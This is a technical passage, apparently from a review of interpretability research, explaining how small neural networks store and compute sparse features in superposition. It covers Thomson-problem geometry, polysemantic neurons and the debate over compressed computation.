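The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find where equal electric charges come to rest when they can move freely over the surface of a sphere. Four charges form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube.

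The connection comes from the loss for inputs with one active feature. Suppose that every stored feature has a direction of length 1 and that the biases are zero. The part of the loss that rewards storing features is then constant, and what remains is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Each direction is a point on a sphere in m dimensions, and the sum acts like an energy that pushes nearby points apart. Elhage and colleagues call this a generalized Thomson problem. In the original problem, electric charges repel at every distance, but here the repulsion stops once two directions are 90 degrees apart, because beyond that the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it.

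This cutoff may explain why the average stays at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposite pairs on perpendicular axes reach that limit. Pairs are therefore the densest arrangement in which a single active feature causes no false readings. Tetrahedra and triangles also have only negative overlaps, but they hold fewer features per dimension. Pentagons and square antiprisms hold more than two features per dimension, so some of their overlaps must be positive. In the trained pentagons, a slight negative bias and directions longer than 1 reduced the resulting false readings.

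The triangle and the tetrahedron can also be described by the information they lose. Storing n features in n − 1 dimensions means discarding one direction in the space of inputs. If the features are sparse and equally important, the best direction to discard is (1, 1, …, 1), the pattern in which every feature is equally active, because it almost never occurs. Discarding it arranges three features in a triangle and four in a tetrahedron.

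### Small shapes in perpendicular subspaces

The network had 30 dimensions, yet the shapes in it have at most three. Some solutions of the Thomson problem suggest a reason, because they split into smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. The line through the poles is perpendicular to the plane of the equator, so the bipyramid is a triangle plus an opposite pair on a separate axis. The three features in the triangle have D = 2/3 and the other two have D = 1/2, which adds up to 3. Elhage and colleagues found these two values and no cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Likewise, seven charges split into a pentagon and a pair, and the six corners of an octahedron are three pairs.

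Arrangements in higher dimensions may often split into perpendicular subspaces in the same way. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, so splitting limits how many others can interfere with any one feature. This matters because interference from many features at once could severely harm the network's performance.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove part of this. They study the matrix F = WWᵀ, which does not depend on how the features are labeled. Their example is a layer with three dimensions and five features. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on the perpendicular axis. F stretches every vector in the plane by a factor of 3/2 and every vector on the axis by a factor of 2, without turning them, so the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. A feature that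 lies in an eigenspace with stretching factor λ has D = |wᵢ|²/λ, which gives 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair, as before.

The theorem assumes that the values of D add up to exactly m, the most they can. The denominator of D, multiplied by |wᵢ|², is wᵢᵀFwᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), so Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

The right-hand sides, summed over all features, equal m. If the values of D also sum to m, each inequality must be an equality, which requires each wᵢ to lie entirely in one eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, and those in the same eigenspace form a tight frame.

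To check the assumption, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity. The values of D added up to approximately m throughout, but fell slightly short when the features were very sparse. In those networks, a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

The theorem is less specific than the list of shapes. It doesn't limit the size of the eigenspaces, so a network could satisfy it with one tight frame that fills all its dimensions. A value of D doesn't determine the shape either. Two perpendicular directions in a plane, together with the same two rotated by 45 degrees, form a tight frame in which every feature has D = 1/2, yet no two of the directions are opposite. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use a further test, based on the symmetries of WᵀW, to identify shapes. Scherlis and colleagues had already derived the division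 into perpendicular blocks in 2022 for any network that uses its full capacity.

### Making one feature rarer

Real features differ in how often they occur. To test how this affects the shape, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. They set each feature to be active with probability 0.05, then varied that probability for one feature. When all the probabilities were equal, the features formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was more common, the other four moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer to it.

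The pentagon stretched in this way until the odd feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The best solution then changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped. Each shape has its own loss curve, and the switch happens where the two curves cross.

Training often failed to reach the better shape, because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights that lowers the loss) does not easily move a network from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. They note that this problem is much worse in two dimensions than in three. The clean pictures therefore show the best solutions they found, and a single run may end in a different arrangement.

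### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Some features also tend to occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in photographs, or corners, windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of features that are always active together but vary independently in strength. They also made anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature can be active at a time.

When two on/off features share a dimension as an opposite pair, their readings are wrong only when both are on, so there is no error if they never occur together. If they always occur together, they always cancel, and the dimension is useless.

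The results from trained networks fit this reasoning. When four features in two dimensions formed two anticorrelated pairs, the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. When they formed two correlated pairs, the features in each pair were at right angles, and each feature's opposite belonged to the other pair. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, and the features in each pair lay side by side on a hexagon.

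Larger networks also tended to place correlated features at right angles. In one with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, while directions from different sets overlapped. If trained models do the same, someone who studies only a narrow range of inputs could treat the active features as if they were not in superposition. Elhage and colleagues warn that this approach would not support claims about a model's behaviour on all inputs.

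If a network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it can merge them, storing their shared component (a + b)/√2 and losing the difference between them. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which data varies most, would do the same. The number of the three correlated pairs that merged depended on sparsity. All six features stayed separate when p was below about 0.05. One pair merged between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three had merged by about 0.25.

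### Jumps between shapes during training

Shapes also change while a network trains. Elhage and colleagues tracked D for every feature in a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some values stayed level for a while, then jumped and changed places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such small jumps. In another network, with two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, the features went through a series of distinct geometric rearrangements during training. They usually ended up in an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

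In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) explain some of these jumps for networks with two dimensions. They simplified the data so that exactly one feature is active in each input, which let them write an explicit formula for the loss. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Training can therefore linger near one polygon before moving to another with a lower loss.

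With six features, a pentagon that leaves out the sixth has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048. Most of the pentagon's loss, about 0.056, comes from the missing feature. Elhage and colleagues had written that networks do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon. The two results are compatible because features that never occur together are anticorrelated, so crowding them adds less to the loss.

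Chen and colleagues also measured each solution's complexity with the local learning coefficient. In simple cases, this is half the number of independent changes to the weights and biases that raise the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because storing the sixth feature constrains two more weights and a bias. During training, each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated complexity, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

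A similar sequence appears in Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it on data. The simpler polygon is more probable when there is little data, and the more accurate one becomes more probable as data accumulates. Chen and colleagues confirmed the main switch that the theory predicts. They also hypothesize that a Bayesian switch of this kind underlies each jump in ordinary training.

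### Training examples in place of features

All these networks were trained on fresh synthetic data throughout. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues instead trained the ReLU output model on a fixed set of T examples. The model had two hidden dimensions for 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. They rescaled every input to length 1.

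With few training examples, the feature directions had no clear structure, but the activations for the T examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, and each example had a dimensionality of 2/T. The network had memorised the examples and stored them the way other networks store features. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the rest. Between these regimes, neither structure was clear, and the loss on new data rose and then fell as the number of examples grew.

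Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the pattern, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to switch to features, compared with about 5,000 for the original networks. He found that the switch came when each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, at least in networks with two dimensions. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, that example occupied one corner of the pentagon and four features occupied the others.

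A regular shape is therefore weak evidence about what a network has stored. Someone who found a regular polygon in a small network's activations could not conclude from the activations alone that its corners represent general properties of the input.

### Other losses and larger networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance they were partly a quirk of the toy model. Later studies of other small networks support this suspicion.

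In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, which has a different task, the features always formed one large block. They relate this to the constraints that come with block size. A small block has to use a whole number of dimensions, which restricts how the network can divide its capacity among features. A large block leaves that division free but restricts the lengths of the directions more. Features can therefore share dimensions even on a task where they don't form small shapes.

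Size also matters, even with the original task. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained networks with up to 8,192 equally common features, using separate matrices to store and to read them. In a triangle or a pentagon, each feature overlaps strongly with a few others. To test for this, they computed, for each feature,

Λ = Σ|overlap|³ / (Σ overlap²)^(3/2),

where the sums run over all the other features. If a feature overlaps with just one other, as in an opposite pair, Λ is 1. For a triangle it is 0.71, and for q equal overlaps it is 1/√q. As the networks grew, the largest value of Λ for any feature fell towards 0, so no small group of overlaps dominated. The interference with each feature was a sum of many small contributions and looked like Gaussian noise.

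Cowsik and colleagues then built a set of weights by hand with the same overall statistics as the trained ones but a very different, highly regular pattern that looks like a Persian rug. The loss with these weights matched that of the trained networks. At this size, the loss depends on how large the overlaps typically are, not on their arrangement.

Guo and colleagues place the regular shapes in the regime where both the number of dimensions and the number of active features are small. In their networks with 10,000 features, they could predict the loss by treating the directions as nearly random, with an average squared overlap of

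(r − m)/(m(r − 1)),

where r is the number of stored features. This is the lowest average that r directions of equal length can have, and only a tight frame reaches it. The large networks therefore agree with the spectral theorem and with the pentagon on one point: the total overlap is close to its minimum. The division into triangles, pairs and pentagons is the part that doesn't carry over.

### When interference helps

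So far, interference has been a cost that the network keeps small or filters out. Prieto and colleagues show that it can be useful when features are correlated. Before the ReLU and the bias, the reading of feature i is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ.

Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. Each feature's own contribution to its output is then only half of the correct value, and interference from the other feature supplies the other half. More generally, if the values of n features always lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a linear network can recover all of them exactly from m dimensions.

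The linear solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to m, whereas filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, which brings the sum to about n. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favours the linear solution, and so does a very narrow layer. The correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues did not benefit in this way, because the two features in a pair had independent strengths and merging them destroyed information.

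Prieto and colleagues first trained the ReLU output model on 12 synthetic features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle in the order of the cycle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. The change at six fits the limit of 2m directions described above, since 12 features in opposite pairs need six dimensions.

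The researchers then used real text, where they still knew the features exactly. Each of the 10,000 features recorded whether a common word appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the training set had about 1.6 million passages. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Related words lay close together instead of moving apart as repelling charges would.

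In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with. When "December" is in a passage, its interference raises the reading for "Christmas", which usually makes that reading more accurate. If a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out. PCA finds the same circle in the word data without any network, so the circle comes from the way people write about months. Researchers have also found circles of months inside language models, and this experiment suggests one way they could arise.

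## When neurons in small networks respond to one feature or several

Showing that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form requires a different network from the ones described so far, because the narrow layer of the ReLU output model has no privileged basis. Whether one of that layer's coordinates responds to one feature or several is therefore arbitrary.

### A hidden layer with neurons

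Elhage and colleagues gave the layer a privileged basis by adding a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

This is called the ReLU hidden layer model. Each row of W now corresponds to a neuron and each column to a feature, so the weights show which features a neuron responds to. A monosemantic neuron has one sizeable weight in its row, and a polysemantic neuron has several.

The networks had n = 10 features and m = 5 neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks are hard to train, so at each sparsity level the researchers trained 1,000 and examined the one with the lowest loss.

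| p | Features stored | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2, sharing three features |
| 0.15 | 7 | 2 | 3, sharing five features |
| 0.12 | 7 | 1 | 4, sharing six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | 0 | 5, sharing eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 10 | 0 | 5, sharing ten features |

As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them and had fewer monosemantic neurons. For p between about 0.12 and 0.5, the same network had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

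Neurons that share features distinguish them by which neurons are active. When p is between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features have a neuron each, and the next three share two neurons. One of these three raises both neurons, and each of the others raises one neuron and lowers the other. Since the ReLU sets a lowered neuron to zero, the three features produce three different patterns: both neurons active, only the first, or only the second. At the highest sparsity, each of the ten features corresponds to a different pair of the five neurons, which form exactly ten pairs.

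Picking the best of 1,000 networks identifies good solutions but doesn't show how often training finds them, although Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar. A more serious weakness is that the network only has to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes all of them positive. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, adding a bias of 1 keeps it from going negative, so the ReLU does nothing. Without hidden biases, a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues kept the network tiny partly to avoid this problem, which they consider a significant weakness of the model. Their absolute-value network, described in the next section, needs its hidden ReLU.

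### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In the ReLU hidden layer model, neurons become polysemantic because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues show in *Incidental polysemanticity* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough.

Their network computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n) and no biases. Exactly one feature is active in each input, at strength 1. The hidden layer has no activation function. Instead, the loss includes an L1 penalty, which charges λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations. The penalty singles out the axes because it is cheaper to concentrate a feature on one coordinate than to spread it out. A feature with a weight of 1 on one neuron costs λ, while a feature with weights of 0.71 on two neurons costs 1.41λ. Lecomte and colleagues therefore call the coordinates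 neurons. The full loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of feature i.

One good solution gives each feature its own neuron. In another, two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1. The dot product of these weights is negative, so the output ReLU removes the interference. The penalty is also the same for both solutions, so they have equal loss, and which one the network learns depends on its random initial weights.

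At first, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Leaving aside a constant factor, weights larger than

λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²)

grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until only one neuron is left. This is usually the neuron on which the feature had its largest weight at the start.

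Two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, can end up on the same neuron by chance. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the features don't interfere, so the neuron stays polysemantic.

The expected number of such neurons follows from counting pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a probability of 1/m of favouring the same neuron and a probability of 1/2 of having opposite signs there, which gives about

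n²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths, and the counts followed the formula, including the factor of 1/4 to a fair approximation. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons.

A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. When two features with opposite weights are both active, they cancel, so sharing a neuron would then be a disadvantage. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring. They also acknowledge that L1 penalties on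 activations are not very common. Their later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

Another hypothesis, listed in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is that random disturbances in training, such as dropout, which switches neurons off at random, lead to redundant representations and so to polysemantic neurons. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied linear autoencoders that have non-negative activations and minimize energy use. They derived exact conditions under which the best such network gives each variable its own neurons. The combinations of values that the variables take must be sufficiently spread out, but the variables need not be statistically independent.

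### Training for monosemantic neurons

If some polysemantic neurons are accidents of training, a different training procedure might avoid them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this on a task for which a hidden ReLU layer is useful. They used 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, and the network had to recover all 512 values from this input. It had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, its only nonlinearity, and a linear output layer.

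Each neuron's response was recorded as each feature was activated alone. A neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response.

Networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, reached the same loss whether their neurons were mostly monosemantic or often polysemantic. Which kind developed depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features.

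The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. This left every neuron inactive and the network unable to learn, so they moved the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They stopped moving them this way for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate.

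With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss of the more monosemantic networks was not visibly different from that of networks trained in the usual way. With 256 to 512, their loss was slightly higher, and with more than 512 it was lower. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. But extra neurons require more computation. When the researchers tried to reduce computation by giving the layers sparse random connections, the loss rose so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

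Even the most monosemantic networks with 64 input dimensions had 65 highly polysemantic neurons. Those with 32 input dimensions had 33, and those with 128 had 130. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly compute a linear function of the input that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. They respond to many features because they combine them, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain their polysemanticity.

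In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, denser features made neurons more polysemantic, the opposite of the effect in the ReLU hidden layer model. The change began when about 16 features were active at a time, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128. Sparsity has different effects because the two tasks limit the network in different ways. Elhage and colleagues gave their network too few neurons, and sharing neurons causes less error when features are sparse. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues are limited by their 64 input dimensions. When more than 64 features are active, the network can no longer recover them exactly and shifts to an approximate method that uses polysemantic neurons.

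### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Another way to test whether sharing neurons harms a network is to give it more neurons but no more connections. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this with a logic task in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. The input is a list of 32 true-or-false values in eight groups of four, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four values in at least one group are true. Each group, or clause, counts as a feature. A neuron can detect a clause if it has positive weights on the four values and a bias negative enough that all four must be true for it to respond.

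Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons, then replaced each neuron with two and divided its inputs between them. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights unchanged, and trained the split and unsplit networks further. The unsplit network reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting the inputs at random raised this to 88.7 percent, and splitting them so that the inputs of each clause stayed together raised it to 99.4 percent.

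Random splitting can help because two clauses collide fully only if all eight of their inputs go to the same neuron. Splitting each neuron in two doubles the number of neurons in which a pair of clauses could collide, but the chance of a collision in any one of them is 1/2⁸, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. The features' total dimensionality (the sum of D) rose after splitting. When the researchers varied the number of neurons, larger increases in total dimensionality accompanied larger gains in accuracy.

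Kong and colleagues interpret these results as support for the superposition hypothesis. Their main example is weak evidence for it, because the unsplit network's eight neurons could have solved the task perfectly by each detecting one of the eight clauses. Training didn't produce that solution. Their wider experiments fit the hypothesis better. With eight neurons, the gains from splitting grew as they added clauses, up to about 16, and then levelled off. The gains shrank when they kept eight clauses and added neurons.

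Splitting neurons also improved small image classifiers, most of all those with few neurons. Here, the researchers had to guess which inputs belonged together, and their grouping did about as well as a random one. They suspect their grouping didn't match the real features. As a control, they gave other networks the same number of neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks but let the new neurons' inputs overlap. These networks generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the gains.

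### Telling the causes apart

A polysemantic neuron's responses don't show whether its layer has more features than neurons. The directions of the features that share the neuron may not show this either. Two features that share a neuron by accident point in opposite directions, as an opposite pair does in a layer with more features than neurons. They also meet Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition, because their directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers both. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the number of recoverable features in the whole layer, which, as Shi and colleagues note, a list of neuron labels can't establish.

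Widening the layer could help distinguish the causes. A shortage of neurons ends when there are as many neurons as features, but Lecomte and colleagues estimate that accidental sharing continues until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. Training the same network from several random starts could also help, since which features share a neuron by accident should change between runs. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share, so features that share neurons because of a shortage may form the same groups more consistently.

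Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a way to separate two features that share a neuron by accident. They would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Each copy might then take over one feature. They leave open whether anyone could identify accidental sharing from the trained weights alone.

Finding some monosemantic neurons in a layer doesn't rule out superposition in that layer. In the ReLU hidden layer model with p between 0.2 and 0.5, three of the five neurons each respond to a single feature, yet the layer stores six features.

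## Small networks that compute with shared neurons

A network only has to return a feature's value to store it, but to compute with the feature it has to produce something that is not a weighted sum of its inputs, such as the feature's absolute value or whether two features are both active. Only activation functions make this possible, so the number of neurons limits how much a layer can compute. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates superposition that only carries information through a narrow layer from superposition that helps with the task itself. The third claim of 2022, which concerns the second kind, is that a layer can compute more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons by sharing neurons among those functions.

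### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value because two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. The features were sparse as before, but their active values now ranged from −1 to 1. The network was

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b),

with separate matrices for reading the features into the neurons and for producing the outputs. The output ReLU cannot do the work alone. If the hidden layer were linear, each output could only rise or only fall as its feature went from −1 to 1, whereas the absolute value falls and then rises.

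With three features and six neurons, the network learned the two-neuron method for each feature. The main experiment had n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. Without sharing, 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense. When they were sparse enough, the network shared its neurons and represented more features than it had neurons, and its outputs still usefully approximated the absolute values.

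At intermediate sparsity, many neurons stayed monosemantic, mostly those for the most important features, while a few became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. Someone looking only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it detects just its primary feature, but its weaker activations would come from several features. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

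Making the features sparser changes the task, so comparing losses across sparsities doesn't show how much the network gained by sharing neurons. A fairer test compares a trained network with the best network that doesn't share neurons, at the same sparsity. Later studies took that approach.

### Asymmetric sharing

Elhage and colleagues also traced how one of these networks shared its neurons. Most of its weights implemented the ordinary recipe, but two pairs of neurons did something else. In each pair, one neuron served two features with very different weights. In their example, the neuron reads the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −1/2, and it passes its value on to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. It therefore handles positive values of the first feature and negative values of the second:

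| Only active feature | Neuron's value | Passed to first output | Passed to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 1 | 2 | 1 (correct: 1) | 4 (correct: 0) |
| Second, at −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (correct: 0) | 1 (correct: 1) |

Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength. The first feature interferes strongly with the second's output, while the second interferes only slightly with the first's. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would have caused a false signal of 1 in the other's output.

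Because of the asymmetry, nearly all the interference falls on the second output, where another neuron can remove it. This neuron responds when the first feature is positive and has a strongly negative weight to the second output. If it contributes −5, for example, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore misses the second feature whenever the first is positive, but this rarely matters if both are sparse. Two separate neurons could have computed the same two halves without any interference, so the pair saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron is also used for other computations. Elhage and colleagues believe that a few weights that did not fit this account act as small conditional biases.

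### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. As a test case, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplies the x, so the neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLUs. A fixed random matrix gave each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the matrix's transpose read the outputs back.

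The obvious solution without sharing gives 50 of the 100 features a neuron each and ignores the rest. The squared error for an ignored feature averages 1/6 when that feature is active, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 for positive values and is 0 for negative ones. Averaged over all 100 features, this solution has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss and used several neurons for each feature.

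It therefore appeared to compute in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question, so they used a new term, "compressed computation".

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. Writing the features into this space and reading them back therefore gives x − Mx instead of x, where M is a matrix that holds the overlaps with their signs reversed. Since the target is x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

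ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes a little of every active feature into the targets for the other features. An ordinary 50-neuron network trained on these mixed targets reproduced the original results.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. Replacing the M from the embedding with a random one restored the advantage, which grew with the size of the entries until their standard deviation reached about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean target, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. This suggests that mixing was not just a training aid that helped the network find a truly shared solution.

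The weights suggest how mixing helps. Sharing a neuron makes one feature leak into another's output, which is always an error on a clean target but can match part of the mixed target. The trained network's linear map from inputs to outputs correlated strongly with M, and its neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that M emphasizes. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from M alone. These beat the naive solution, but by less than the trained weights did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the tests on the clean target are hard to reconcile with a network that computes 100 ReLUs.

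### Training on the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a version of the network that does share its neurons. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely researchers correcting their own work. The new network has 100 features, 50 hidden neurons without biases and a linear output layer. It has no residual connection, so M is zero and the target is exactly ReLU(x). Each feature is active with probability p = 0.02, so two are active at a time on average.

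Removing the residual connection was not enough, because a network trained on the squared error computed half the features almost perfectly and dropped the rest. The network computed all 100 features about equally well when it was trained on the fourth power of the error instead. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how even the errors were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. It was 0.999 for the squared error, and it would be 1 if half the errors were zero and the other half were equal. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts.

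On the fourth-power loss, the naive solution did 28 times worse than the trained network. A stronger baseline, which also adds a constant to the outputs of the dropped features, did 26 times worse, and a random network did 56 times worse.

The input weights fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights on five to seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Two codewords therefore share only about half a neuron on average.

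When one feature is active at a positive value, the neurons in its codeword respond and the small negative weights keep the others at zero. When the feature is negative, the neurons in its codeword stay at zero and the others barely respond. The output layer nearly reverses the input layer. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that best undoes them. Because the codewords overlap so little, the output layer reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its codeword.

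Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by taking the pattern of activation strengths that one feature produces and placing it on the codeword neurons of another. If the codeword identifies the feature, the output should switch to the second feature. They tested every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the output switched each time.

They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output layer. This rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Random codewords of five neurons each gave 1.90 times the loss, which fell to 1.12 times when every neuron had the same number of features and the codewords overlapped less. The regularity and small overlaps of the codewords therefore matter, but other codewords with these properties work about as well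 as the ones training found. The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which the researchers only partly understand. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation.

The network returns only about 0.81 of each positive value. Shrinking the outputs makes the active feature's output slightly too low, but it also reduces the false signals in the many outputs that should be zero.

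### Why the exponent matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expected the fourth power to favour sharing because it penalizes large errors more heavily. A calculation with one active feature at a time shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each of the 100 features is active alone, at strength 1. The outputs form a 100-by-100 table that should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since all the outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, the table has rank at most 50, and such a table cannot have a total squared error below 50. The naive solution already reaches this limit, with 50 errors of size 1, so sharing neurons cannot lower the squared error on these inputs.

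Now consider a shared solution that returns 0.8 of the active feature and leaks about 0.08 into each of the other 99 outputs, which is roughly the least leakage that 50 neurons allow. The average errors per active feature are:

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features with a neuron each, 50 dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 100 features with shared neurons | 0.67 | 0.006 |

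The naive solution has the lower squared error, but sharing neurons reduces the fourth-power error by a factor of almost 90. The measured factor is smaller, at 28, but the network's real inputs vary in strength and often contain several active features.

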